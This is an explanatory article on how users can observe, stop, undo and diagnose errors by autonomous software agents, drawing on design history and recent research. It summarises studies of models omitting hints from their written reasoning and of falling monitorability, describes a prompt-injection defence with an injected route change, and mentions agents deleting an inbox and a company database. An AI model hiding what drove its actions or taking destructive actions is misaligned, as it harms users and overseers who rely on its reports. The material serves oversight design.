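# Correcting an autonomous software agent after it errs: reading its plan, stopping it, undoing its work and finding the cause

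## Why an agent is harder to correct than an ordinary program

An autonomous software agent is a program that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal a user has set. In most agents today, a language model (a program that continues text) chooses the steps. Such agents write and test code, sort mail, make bookings and edit shared documents, and they may work for many minutes without input from the user. When an agent errs, the user has to correct it, which means seeing what it is about to do, stopping it, reversing what it did, finishing the job by hand and finding out why it erred.

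People have corrected ordinary programs for half a century with familiar tools, such as the undo command or the button that closes a frozen application. Those tools depend on properties that ordinary programs have and agents mostly lack.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A second, ordinary program, called the harness, passes the model its input and carries out the actions requested in its output. An action, such as editing a file or sending an email, is one call to a tool that reads or changes something outside the model. *Agent Loop*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes a cycle of calling the model, checking whether its output contains a tool request, running the tool if so, and calling the model again with the result. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a request.

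ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* follows a coding agent through one such job. The user asks it to fix a bug in a program's login code. The agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to see which fail, edits the code, runs the tests again, fixes a formatting error and tests once more. The model reasons at each step, while the harness runs the commands, collects their output, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends.

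The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the harness has to supply it. In GitHub's *The agent loop*, each pass through the loop makes exactly one call to the model, and each call contains the full conversation so far, including the user's message and every earlier action and result. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. The harness must therefore manage what stays in the conversation. OpenAI's engineers learned some of their methods for running the loop from bugs that users reported, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

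An instruction such as "ask me before you book anything" is text in the conversation, so it works only while it is still there and only if the model's next output complies. A rule in the harness is more reliable because it is code that can refuse an action whatever the model outputs. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes controls of this kind that let developers manage tools, permissions and cost limits. But the harness handles actions one at a time and doesn't necessarily hold the plan, meaning the steps the agent will take next.

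### A workshop on the wrong dates

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a workshop out of May. The agent takes six steps:

1. It reads the calendar and the guest list.
2. It changes the date in a shared agenda to 10–11 June.
3. It moves the calendar entry.
4. It cancels the May hotel, for a fee of $200.
5. It books a hotel for 10–11 June, which the user can cancel for $150.
6. It emails the 40 guests.

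The user wanted 17–18 June.

If each step is one action and the model requests one action at a time, the run takes seven calls to the model, and the last produces a report that the workshop has moved. Every tool did what the agent requested, and no error message appeared. But the agent had the wrong week by step 2, and later steps copied it into the calendar, a hotel's booking records and 40 inboxes.

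The damage from the mistake depends almost entirely on when the user notices it. After step 3, the repair takes two edits. Step 4 adds no expense, because the workshop was leaving May anyway and the user would have owed the $200 on the right dates too. After step 5, the repair costs $150. After step 6, it also requires a second email to 40 people, some of whom may already have bought train tickets. Some of these steps can be reversed exactly, some only for a fee, and some not at all. Real users have lost more than a hotel fee. An OpenClaw agent deleted an inbox, and another agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS.

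### What correction rests on in ordinary software

If the user does the same job by hand, in a calendar, a word processor and a mail program, she issues every command herself. If her finger slips as she types 17 June, she is probably looking at the field and can see the mistake. She knows what she intends and is present at every step, so she checks the work as she goes without thinking of it as checking.

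A user who makes a mistake in an ordinary program can press undo. A text system that computer scientists at Brown University began in 1968 could undo only the last command, and programs that could undo a series of commands followed in the 1980s. The usual design represents each command as an object with one method to perform it and another to reverse it. The program puts each object on a stack as the command runs, and undo removes the top object and calls its reversing method. That method may compute an inverse, such as moving a shape back by the distance the user dragged it, or restore a saved copy of whatever the command changed. A program can also save its complete state after every command, which is simple but wasteful, or keep only the starting state and replay all the commands except the last.

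Even in an ordinary program, undoing an earlier command while keeping the later ones is much harder than undoing the most recent one, because the later commands may depend on it. For example, a user may want to undo the creation of a paragraph that she has since edited. Designers have proposed several rules for such cases, and they give different results.

When undo can't fix a failure, the user ends the program. The operating system tracks every process, or running copy of a program, and can end one even if it doesn't respond. Ending a process doesn't remove text already on the disk, and on Unix-like systems any other processes it started may well keep running.

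To find out why a program failed, a programmer runs it under a debugger, which pauses it at a chosen line, shows the values in memory and the next instruction, and then advances one instruction at a time. She can read the possible branches in the source code beforehand, although which one the program takes may depend on the data. Given the same input, a simple program will usually fail the same way again, so she can watch the failure as often as she likes.

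Ordinary programs can also do things that are hard or impossible to reverse. The undo command usually cannot reverse a save, a mail program cannot recall a message once the recipient has read it, and a carelessly written script can wipe a disk in seconds. Agents therefore differ from ordinary programs in degree, but a person can read the script before running it, just as the sender read the email before sending it.

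### What an agent lacks

With the agent, the user issues one command, "move the workshop out of May", and the agent issues the remaining commands itself. The person who knows about 17 June is therefore no longer involved when the agent enters the new date.

The harness can act as a debugger up to a point. It can pause between the model's request and the tool's execution and show the user what is pending, much like single-stepping, but this reveals only the next step. At step 2, the June hotel booking may not exist anywhere as readable data, because the model will produce that request three calls later, from a conversation that by then contains results nobody has seen yet. There is no source code that lays out the branches, and the model itself consists of billions of numbers that can't be read as instructions. Agents often write out a list of intended steps, but the list is text like the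 rest of the conversation, and nothing in the loop forces later actions to match it.

Undoing the agent's work is harder. The shared agenda may keep a version history, the hotel keeps a booking under its own terms, and the mail server keeps a copy of a message it cannot recall. These are separate services, quite possibly run by different companies, and none has a record of what the others did. The harness can store all six actions in order. This record, called a trace, is useful, but an undo list also needs an inverse for each command, which somebody has to write. The inverse of moving a calendar entry is to move it back. The inverse of booking a hotel is a different request that incurs a $150 charge, and emailing 40 guests has no inverse. The word processor's hard case, in which later steps depend on the mistake, is worse here because other people may have taken those steps. For example,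 a guest may read the email and change her flight, a step that no undo list would include.

An agent can also act faster than its user can review what it does. At ten seconds per call, a user would need fifty minutes to read three hundred calls, and OpenAI's figure is hundreds in one turn. That is a long time to spend checking work she delegated to save time. If she reads more slowly than the agent acts, she sees its actions only after it has taken them. Making the agent wait for her at every step would prevent this, but would also remove much of its autonomy.

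Killing the harness ends the loop, since nothing else carries out the model's requests, but it doesn't stop everything the loop started. ByteByteGo lists shell commands among the things a coding agent can run, and a shell command can start another program or schedule one for later. The hotel will still complete a booking request that has already been sent. Killing the harness can also leave the job partly done. Between steps 4 and 5, the workshop has no hotel at all, which is arguably worse than having the wrong one.

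### Norman's complaint

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes on design, listed most of these difficulties in 1994, when agents could do very little. His examples in *How Might People Interact with Agents* include agents that set up schedules, reserve hotels and meeting rooms, and arrange transport without human intervention, which are nearly the same tasks as in the workshop example. The essay appeared in the July issue of *Communications of the ACM*, an issue on intelligent agents, and again in a 1997 book.

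Norman expected the main difficulties to be social. He argued that people need to feel in control of what machines do for them, and that their mistrust of automation was justified because engineers had a poor record with large, complex systems. He wanted built-in safeguards against runaway computation, privacy for users, and a requirement that agents get explicit permission before taking expensive or unwanted actions. He also wanted users to be able to find out what an agent has done on their behalf, and always to be able to trace the actual sequence of acts and undo any that seem unwarranted. He acknowledged that "we don't yet know how to do this."

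A tidy progress display can make a user feel in control while the agent sends emails the user would have stopped. Norman recognized this difference and asked for both a technical structure that guarantees control and a picture of the agent's work that reassures the user. He predicted that people would at first want a report of every action. As they came to trust the agent, complete reporting would annoy them, and they would want only the option of it, much as people like being able to check their bank records but seldom find an error. This seems right, and it means that users will watch the agent less closely as its record of success grows, even though its next error could do as much harm as before.

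### Shneiderman against Maes

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated at two conferences whether to build such agents at all. A magazine printed excerpts as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, acts on them in rapid, small and reversible steps, and sees the result within a tenth of a second. One of his demonstrations plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days before a decision on their treatment, which the rules limited to 25. Many cases far exceeded the limit. The plot also showed odd lines of dots, which his team first took for a bug but which turned out to be drug arrests that had all come in from one county on one day. He asked how anyone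 would program an agent to look for a pattern that nobody expects but that people see at once.

More fundamentally, he argued that users are willing to take responsibility for a command when they can predict what it will do. He thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents lets everyone avoid that responsibility by making the computer seem responsible instead. Prediction also matters for safety, he said, because operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms who are unsure what the automation will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it would have helped. He accepted automation that left the user's controls predictable. A car engine adjusts itself constantly and a disk rearranges its files, but people don't mind because the pedal and the save command still do what they expect.

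In a note added to the printed version of the debate, Shneiderman described how a colleague had used his camera to photograph the event. Nearly all the pictures came out blurred, because the autofocus works on a small area in the centre of the frame and the colleague had not known to aim it. Shneiderman divided the blame between himself, for not explaining this, the colleague, and the manufacturer, whose design gave no adequate feedback. Blame for an agent's mistake can be similarly hard to assign.

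Maes argued that direct manipulation dated from a time when one trained person used one machine and everything on it was where that person had put it. By 1997 the screen showed a network that changed by itself and was too complex to draw in one picture. The typical user had no training and had more and more things to keep track of. Maes argued that when people have too much to keep track of, they have to delegate. Someone had already complained in 1994, in a collection at Elon University, that direct manipulation requires the user to start every task explicitly and monitor every event.

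Maes denied that delegation means giving up all control. She compared it to leaving the details to a car mechanic while keeping control of the car. In Kasbah, a system from her laboratory, a user selling a second-hand CD tells the agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, finish within two months and hold out on price until near the end. The agent then haggles alone within those limits. Maes also regarded agents as an addition to good interfaces, and said that users must be able to understand the agent, take control when they want it and bypass the agent altogether. Shneiderman agreed, remarking that he could have written her last slide himself.

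Maes was right that people delegate, and nobody could control hundreds of tool calls by dragging sliders. But she qualified her defence when asked about cockpits and medical systems, saying that she had been working on applications where an error does little harm, such as a wrong web page, because she believed it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. By step 5 the workshop agent no longer meets that condition, and neither do most agents that people now give access to their mail and money. Shneiderman's tests still apply to these agents (can the user predict what the agent does, can the user reverse it, and who is responsible for it), even though his remedy of leaving every action to the user doesn't scale. Horvitz soon tried to join the two positions with principles for combining automated services with direct manipulation, which he illustrated with Lookout, a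 system for scheduling meetings.

### Observable, predictable, directable

Researchers who studied automation in aircraft and control rooms arrived at similar demands. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, say that designers have to build in observability and directability from the beginning. Observability lets users see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, and directability lets them redirect it fluently when they see a need to step in. They say many such systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for the machines' poor communication.

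Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, added predictability. The more an agent adapts, they noted, the harder it is to predict, yet adaptability is what makes it attractive. Their evidence came from flight decks, where the most advanced automation often left pilots wondering what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. Automation can compensate for ice on a wing without the crew noticing until it nears the limit of its authority, and the crew then takes over late and unprepared. For directability, they recommended policies, which are limits on an agent's behaviour that people can change during operation without rewriting the agent or needing its cooperation. A permission rule in a modern harness is such a policy.

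Researchers now tend to take their definitions of observability, predictability and directability from robotics. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines observability as making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the task and surroundings, visible to others. Predictability means that others can reasonably rely on one's actions when they plan their own. Directability means being able to direct others and to take direction from them, whether through a command, a warning or a hint. Johnson and colleagues warn against maximising any of the three, since too much information can be as bad as too little. Where to draw the boundaries between the three is a matter of judgement, and *Quenching Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, from the research organisation MITRE, includes predictability under observability.

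In the workshop example, a user who sees the agenda change to 10 June has observability. If she also knows that the agent will go on to book a hotel and send 40 emails, she has predictability, and she knows she has to act quickly. If she can change the 10 to 17 and have the agent continue from there, she has directability. Each of these loses most of its value without the others. A user without directability could see the wrong date but not correct it before the emails went out, and without observability she wouldn't know that she needed to stop the agent.

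All three concern the present and the next few steps. None covers Norman's other demand, to trace back what the agent did and undo it, perhaps because they came out of work on aircraft and robots, where there is seldom anything to undo. An agent that works in calendars and booking systems leaves many changes that its user could still correct, if she can find them.

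## Reading the agent's plan before and during the run

The workshop agent is easiest to correct before step 2, when it has read the calendar and the guest list but changed nothing. To correct it then, the user has to know that it is about to write 10–11 June. She could look at a plan the agent writes for her, the reasoning text the model produces as it works, or the numbers inside the model as it produces that text. People call all three the agent's plan, but they differ in how they are produced and in how much of the agent's later behavior they determine.

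A written plan is a list of steps that the model writes before starting work, because the harness or the user prompts it to. The list may include tools, dates and prices, or it may be as brief as "update the venue and notify guests". The agent can depart from the plan, as it can from anything else in the conversation.

Written reasoning, often called the chain of thought, is text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Developers train reasoning models to write a lot of it because it improves results on hard problems. It can include considerations that the plan leaves out, such as an old email that proposed 10 June. Some products show the user only a summary of it. As with the plan, the agent may not follow its written reasoning.

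Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each piece of text and produces the next. The model's next output depends entirely on them, so in principle they hold more information than either kind of text. But the model computes new activations for every piece of text it reads or writes, so those at step 2 don't determine what it does at step 5.

### How often agents depart from a written plan

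*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how well three open-weight models followed their own plans. Each model wrote a plan for a task, received the plan back as part of its input, and then worked in an ordinary agent loop that did not enforce the plan. Afterwards, a rule-based checker compared the run with the plan. A run passed if it carried out every checkable step in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between.

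On three of the four benchmarks, between 12% and 45% of runs kept the plan, depending on the model and the benchmark. (The paper's abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out one model's 12% on software bugs.) On the fourth benchmark, a set of browser tasks, 42–68% of runs kept the plan.

The models followed longer plans much less often. On simulated household tasks, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven (the workshop job has six), and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable because a longer plan has more steps to miss. But an agent with an independent 85% chance of following each step would complete 44% of five-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans, so the decline here is steeper than random omissions would produce. Perhaps the tasks with long plans were also harder.

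The exact percentages deserve little weight because two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed poorly with each other (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The checker agreed with them about as poorly. Apparently even a careful reader often can't tell whether a run kept to its plan, and a user who watches actions scroll past is unlikely to do better.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied a plan that comes from the developer instead of the agent. They examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models. The agent's standard instructions are to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix. They call such a plan "only advisory", since nothing enforces it.

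Their compliance score is the geometric mean of three fractions:

- the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run
- the share of the plan's phases that first appear in the right order
- the plan's phases as a share of all phases, planned or performed

An agent that finds the code, fixes it and submits skips two of the four phases. It scores 0.5 on coverage, 0.5 on order and 1 for adding no phases outside the four, and the cube root of their product is about 0.63.

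Compliance varied by model. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproducing test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with no plan. Liu and colleagues suspect that the plan loses influence as file contents and error messages fill the conversation, so in one variant they repeated the plan every five steps. The reminders improved the success rate, raised compliance for one model, and left compliance about the same for the others. On a harder benchmark that the models were less likely to have seen in training, compliance fell by 13% on average.

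But leaving the plan is sometimes right. Without a plan, each model also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one. Much of that was luck, since only 4 to 16 of these fixes per model held up when the researchers repeated the runs. In cases they inspected by hand, the plan had required a test that reproduced the bug, and the model had written a faulty test and then repeatedly failed it. If the harness raised an alert at every departure from the plan, many alerts would be for harmless or even helpful ones.

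The compliance score also doesn't measure what the agent does within each phase. An agent that booked a hotel for the wrong week would still score a perfect 1 if it made the booking at the right point in the sequence.

### Binding the plan to the run

Since the model may drift from the plan, the harness has to enforce it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) treats the plan as a contract that lists which files the agent may read or edit, which checks must pass, which operations are risky and where the work can roll back to. For the workshop, a design of this kind could work as follows:

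1. The harness gives the agent tools that read the calendar, the guest list and hotel prices, and withholds every tool that changes something.
2. The model writes the plan in a fixed form. Each step names one tool and the values the agent will pass to it. The new date is a single field that the later steps refer to.
3. The user reads the plan, edits it and accepts it. The harness stores the accepted version outside the conversation, where the model can't alter it.
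4. Whenever the agent requests an action, the harness compares the tool and the values with the current step. If they match, it runs the action. If they don't, it holds the action and shows the user the difference.
5. If the plan stops working, say because the hotel is full, the agent proposes new steps and the user accepts or edits those. The steps that have already run stay on record.

With step 1 done, the user would see something like this:

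| Step | Permitted tool | Values in the plan | What the harness flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Change the agenda | Edit one named document | New date: **10–11 June** | Any other document or date |
| 3. Move the calendar entry | Edit one named entry | 10–11 June | Any other entry or date |
| 4. Cancel the May hotel | Cancel one named booking | Fee of $200 | Any other booking, or a higher fee |
| 5. Book the new hotel | Make one booking | 10–11 June, $150 to cancel | Other dates or worse terms |
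| 6. Email the guests | Send one message | 40 named addresses, text attached | Extra recipients or changed text |

The wrong date is in the first row, and the agent has not yet spent any money. She changes one field to 17–18 June, and the calendar entry, the booking and the email change with it.

This works only because the plan contains values. "Move the workshop to June, rebook the hotel, tell the guests" is an accurate summary of what the agent will do, but she would have learned nothing from it. For the same reason, the harness needs to check more than which tool the agent uses, since the booking tool is the same for every date. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) measures how much a broader check helps, using 300 workflows written by a language model. In clear cases of drift that a good check should block, a fixed list of permitted tools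 blocked 80 of the 237 actions it met (34%), while a check that also covered the resource and purpose of each action blocked 207 of 223 (93%).

*DRIFT* (2025) describes a defence that also checks values. It is meant to stop prompt injection, in which hostile text on a web page or in an email gives the agent new instructions. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a planner fixes the sequence of tool calls and a checklist of their parameters. If the user asked for a flight from Paris to London and an injected instruction changes the route to London to New York, the tool is permitted but the cities don't match the checklist, so the system blocks the call. The drawback of planning this early is that the agent doesn't yet know which hotels have rooms or who is on the guest list. The workshop design lets the agent read first, so a hostile calendar entry could influence the plan, although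 the user would at least see the resulting plan before it took effect.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) goes further by proving properties of the plan before it runs. The model writes the plan as a small program with states, branches and conditions. A verifier then tries to prove that every tool call meets the tool's stated conditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible path obeys the policies. For example, one airline's policy requires the agent to check that the passenger hasn't already flown part of a reservation before cancelling it. The verifier rejects a plan that looks up the reservation, confirms that the booking is less than 24 hours old and then cancels it, because one path reaches the cancellation without the required check. If a proof fails, the planner receives a diagnosis and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

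A monitor then checks each call during the run and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent may otherwise depart from the plan, which it uses to see which steps remain and to find another route when the monitor blocks a call. A strict mode permits only the planned moves. On 207 tasks with four models, every Soteria run obeyed the rules, compared with at most 93% of runs for the alternatives. Task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. However, someone must first turn the policies into formal rules and check them by hand, and a run that obeys every rule can still get the task wrong.

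The workshop plan is such a case. No policy forbids 10–11 June, the tools accept the date, and it satisfies the request to "move the workshop out of May". Only the user knows about 17 June. Binding therefore makes reading the plan more important, because once she accepts the wrong date, the harness will hold the agent to it.

### Whether users catch the error

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people. Participants supervised an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo as it carried out six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card or booking a flight, in a simulated environment. Some could edit the plan, some could step in during execution, some could do both and some could do neither. Three of the six initial plans had flaws. For each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome.

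Most participants trusted the plan whether or not it was correct. Depending on the task and the group, 75–97% judged it accurately when it was correct, but only 3–27% did when it was flawed. Being able to edit the plan made no significant difference on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, where the initial plan was correct, participants who could edit it judged it slightly less accurately.

Editing also lowered the plans' average quality from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale, mostly because people changed plans that had been perfect. It did improve one flawed plan. That plan had put two currency transactions into one step, and the agent then carried out only one of them. With editing, 10–13% of participants got a correct result, compared with none without it. Reading a plan can't reveal errors that arise only when the agent carries it out. On a travel task, for example, the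 plan was correct but the agent chose the wrong itinerary. Of the participants who could intervene while the agent carried out the plan, 22–23% got the right result, compared with 3–6% of those who couldn't.

The workshop user might do better than these participants, who were crowd workers checking tasks that someone else had set, for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result, with a model that was already old. She knows what she wants and has money at stake. But 10–11 June looks as plausible as the flawed plans they accepted, and He and colleagues found that taking part in both planning and execution increased people's mental load.

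Studies of purpose-built planning tools are more encouraging, though their research question is different. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a group at Microsoft Research, describes a system that writes its plan as a list of plain-language steps, each assigned to one of several specialised agents. The user can edit the plan or ask for a new one, and nothing runs until she accepts it. The group chose plain language over a program because users can read it, although it is somewhat less flexible. If the system needs a new plan during the run, the user has to approve that too.

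Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour each, with three tasks running at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Seven of them edited a plan before the run, usually to add a preference. Four said that the system followed its plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it ignored their changes. Five found the plans wordy or found several ideas packed into one step. The second flaw also led to a missed transaction in the GPT-3.5 study. The average usability score was 74.58 out of 100, although only 41.7% wanted to use the system frequently. The study was small and had no comparison group, but it is decent evidence that users value shared planning. It provides little evidence about whether they notice errors such as a wrong date.

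The larger figures come from a test in which a language model played the user. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly on its own. With a simulated user who had a human-written solution plan for each question, it answered 51.9% correctly. With a simulated user who had no extra information but ran on a more capable model, it answered 42.6%. These gains may not come from shared planning alone, because the simulated user also helped during the run and supplied an answer whenever the system produced none. In the 51.9% condition, the simulated user supplied the answer in 18% of tasks.

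The first results often change what the user wants next, which is a weakness of planning only at the start. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts the plan in a document that the user and the agent both edit. The user can assign each step to herself or to the agent, run a step, correct its output, rewrite the remaining steps and rerun the one she corrected. In a lab study with 16 researchers, Cocoa made the agent easier to steer than a chat interface did and was no harder to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week and valued the explicit division of labour. In the workshop, the user could assign herself the step "choose the new dates", and the agent would have to wait for her.

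*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a related system, Plover, in which users revise the remaining steps while the completed ones stay unchanged as a record. The paper's first author intervened in 26 failed runs and improved 23 of them. Plover's developers present this result as an upper bound, which is fair because few users will know the system as well as the first author.

A question from the agent might work better than a plan. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a user study of planning in spreadsheet agents, sorts users' requirements by whether they first mention them unprompted, in reply to a question, on seeing a plan, or on seeing the agent's edits. The workshop user may well believe she has already specified 17–18 June. She has to state the dates if the agent asks "Which dates in June?", while a plan that already contains a believable date only gives her the chance to object.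 Five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted it to ask more clarifying questions when a task was underspecified.

### Testing written reasoning

A model's reasoning text exists even when nobody has asked for a plan, and a user or a second program can read it during the run. Its value depends on how well it matches what the model is doing. Researchers call reasoning faithful if the steps it states actually produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can learn from it what she needs to know about the model's behaviour. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this work and notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out a key factor.

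Since nobody can look up the steps a model actually took to reach an answer, researchers usually introduce an influence themselves and check whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

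Anthropic ran a similar study in 2025 with six kinds of hint and got lower figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 25% of the hints it had used, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%. *Lie to Me* summarises a later experiment in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The published rates for DeepSeek-R1 run from under 2% to almost 95%. They measure different things, so they shouldn't be averaged, and no single rate should be quoted as the model's faithfulness. They do show that the kind of hint matters a great deal, and that a reasoning model can leave out something that changed its answer. An old email proposing 10 June would act on the workshop agent much like a hint. The agent could take the date from it and write "the new dates are 10–11 June" without mentioning the email, and the user would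 have no reason to question the dates.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on standard benchmarks, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Models that think at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

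Users cannot count on newer models being easier to read. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

### Plans inside the model

A model can also plan without writing anything down. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The rhyme alone doesn't show planning, because a model that produces one word at a time could in principle improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a rhyme.

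The researchers decomposed the activations into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, they found active features for two candidate end words, "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". These interventions make the finding convincing, because changing a feature that merely accompanied the rhyme would not have changed the whole line.

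This planning spans about one line of verse. It shows that text can be an incomplete record of what a model is preparing to write, but it doesn't show that the workshop agent is already planning a hotel booking at step 2, three calls before it requests one.

Users still mostly can't read a model's activations themselves. They need someone to interpret the activations and access to the model's internals, which for a hosted model only the developer has, though anyone can examine an open-weight model. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers said that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. A developer could more plausibly train an automatic detector for a few known patterns and have the harness pause the agent when one appears. Such a detector could help with deception or an attack, but the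 activations behind "10–11 June" may look exactly like those behind any correct date, because the model doesn't represent the date as an error.

### How far to rely on readable reasoning

The best argument for relying on written reasoning is that the conversation is the model's only memory, so anything it finds out at step 2 and needs at step 5 has to be there as text. The model could still work out the same unwritten intention again from the same conversation, so this limits hidden plans but doesn't rule them out. The hint studies may also make written reasoning look less reliable than it is for agents. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question with little written work, so it can leave out the hint without doing worse. A long task that it can solve only by reasoning in writing should give it fewer chances to omit the part that matters. When an intention does appear in the text,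 it is in plain language and takes no extra work to obtain.

An agent's reasoning text does omit things, though, and a reader can't see the omissions or easily predict them. Training can make them more common. Chua and Evans found signs that reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, make its responses less faithful. The text can also be too long. Three of the people who tried Magentic-UI said this of its reasoning text, and an agent that makes hundreds of calls produces far more than they saw. A second model can read the text instead, but it can't report what the text leaves out. The agent's later account of its own error may also leave things out.

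Written reasoning is best treated as a source of warnings. If the user reads "I will use 10–11 June", she has good grounds to stop the agent, even if the text leaves other things out. If she reads nothing worrying, she has learned little and still needs to check the dates in the plan. The harness that compares each booking with the dates she accepted doesn't use the reasoning, so it works equally well when the reasoning is incomplete.

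## Deciding which actions need the user's approval

A user who accepts a plan approves all its steps at once. Many harnesses also hold individual actions during the run until the user allows or refuses them in an approval prompt. Asking about every action could use up the time she saved by delegating, so the harness needs a rule for which actions can go ahead without her approval. A natural starting point is whether she could undo them.

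### Four classes of action

A read-only action, such as looking up the guest list, changes nothing outside the model. A reversible action changes something that the user can restore exactly, such as a private file with a saved copy. A compensable action can't be undone exactly, but the user can make up for it on terms she accepts, as when she cancels a booking for a fee. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone or made up for on acceptable terms.

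Two papers use similar classes under different names. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) has five, numbered R0 to R4, and *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) has four.

| Class | Waghmare and Sufi | Their default policy | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | R0, no effect | Act | Idempotent |
| Reversible | R1, restorable | Act, then notify the user | Reversible |
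| Compensable | R2, compensable | Ask, or stay within a budget the user approved earlier | Compensable |
| Compensable or irreversible, depending on the cost | R3, hard to recover | Ask every time | Compensable or irreversible |
| Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Never act without explicit authorisation | Irreversible |

R3 covers actions whose repair needs another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort. It also includes changes to passwords and access rights.

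"Idempotent" is a misleading name for the read-only class. In computing, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting the workshop's date to 10 June is idempotent, yet it changes the date. Zhai and colleagues give this definition, but they also specify that the class's actions don't change the outside world, and all their examples are reads.

The boundary that matters most for approval is the one between reversible and compensable, because below it the agent acts without asking. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

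1. Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The user, or the agent acting for her, already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may satisfy only the first condition. A harness can often satisfy that condition by copying a file before the agent edits it and confirming that the copy exists. But a copy doesn't help with the third condition, because a colleague who has read the wrong date will still know it after the file is restored.

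The two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Both rules probably give too little weight to the content. A correction repairs most of the harm from a wrong date, but not the harm from a leaked list of salaries. If a harness can detect only that the agent is trying to send an email, it should treat the email as one whose harm a correction can't repair.

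### The workshop, step by step

Applied to the workshop, the classes come out roughly as follows.

| Step | Class | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the calendar and guest list | Read-only (R0) | Nothing |
| 2. Change the shared agenda | Reversible (R1) | Whether a guest has already opened it |
| 3. Move the calendar entry | Reversible (R1) or irreversible (R4) | Whether the guests get a notification |
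| 4. Cancel the May hotel for $200 | Compensable (R2) or hard to recover (R3) | Whether the hotel still has rooms at a known price |
| 5. Book the June hotel | Compensable (R2) | The $150 cancellation fee |
| 6. Email the 40 guests | Irreversible (R4), or compensable for Zhai and colleagues | Whether a correction arrives before anyone buys a ticket |

Step 3 is doubtful because a calendar service may notify everyone on an entry when it moves. If it does, the guests learn the wrong date three steps before the email, and restoring the entry won't undo that. Waghmare and Sufi treat such notifications as incidental and class the action by how easily the user can restore the entry itself, which makes it R1. They acknowledge that the line between incidental notification and intended disclosure needs clearer guidance. Their convention seems too lenient here, because a guest can change her travel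 plans after a calendar notice as easily as after an email. Their system allows rules that depend on an action's arguments, so if the calendar tool can suppress notifications, the harness could allow a silent move without approval and ask the user before one that notifies guests.

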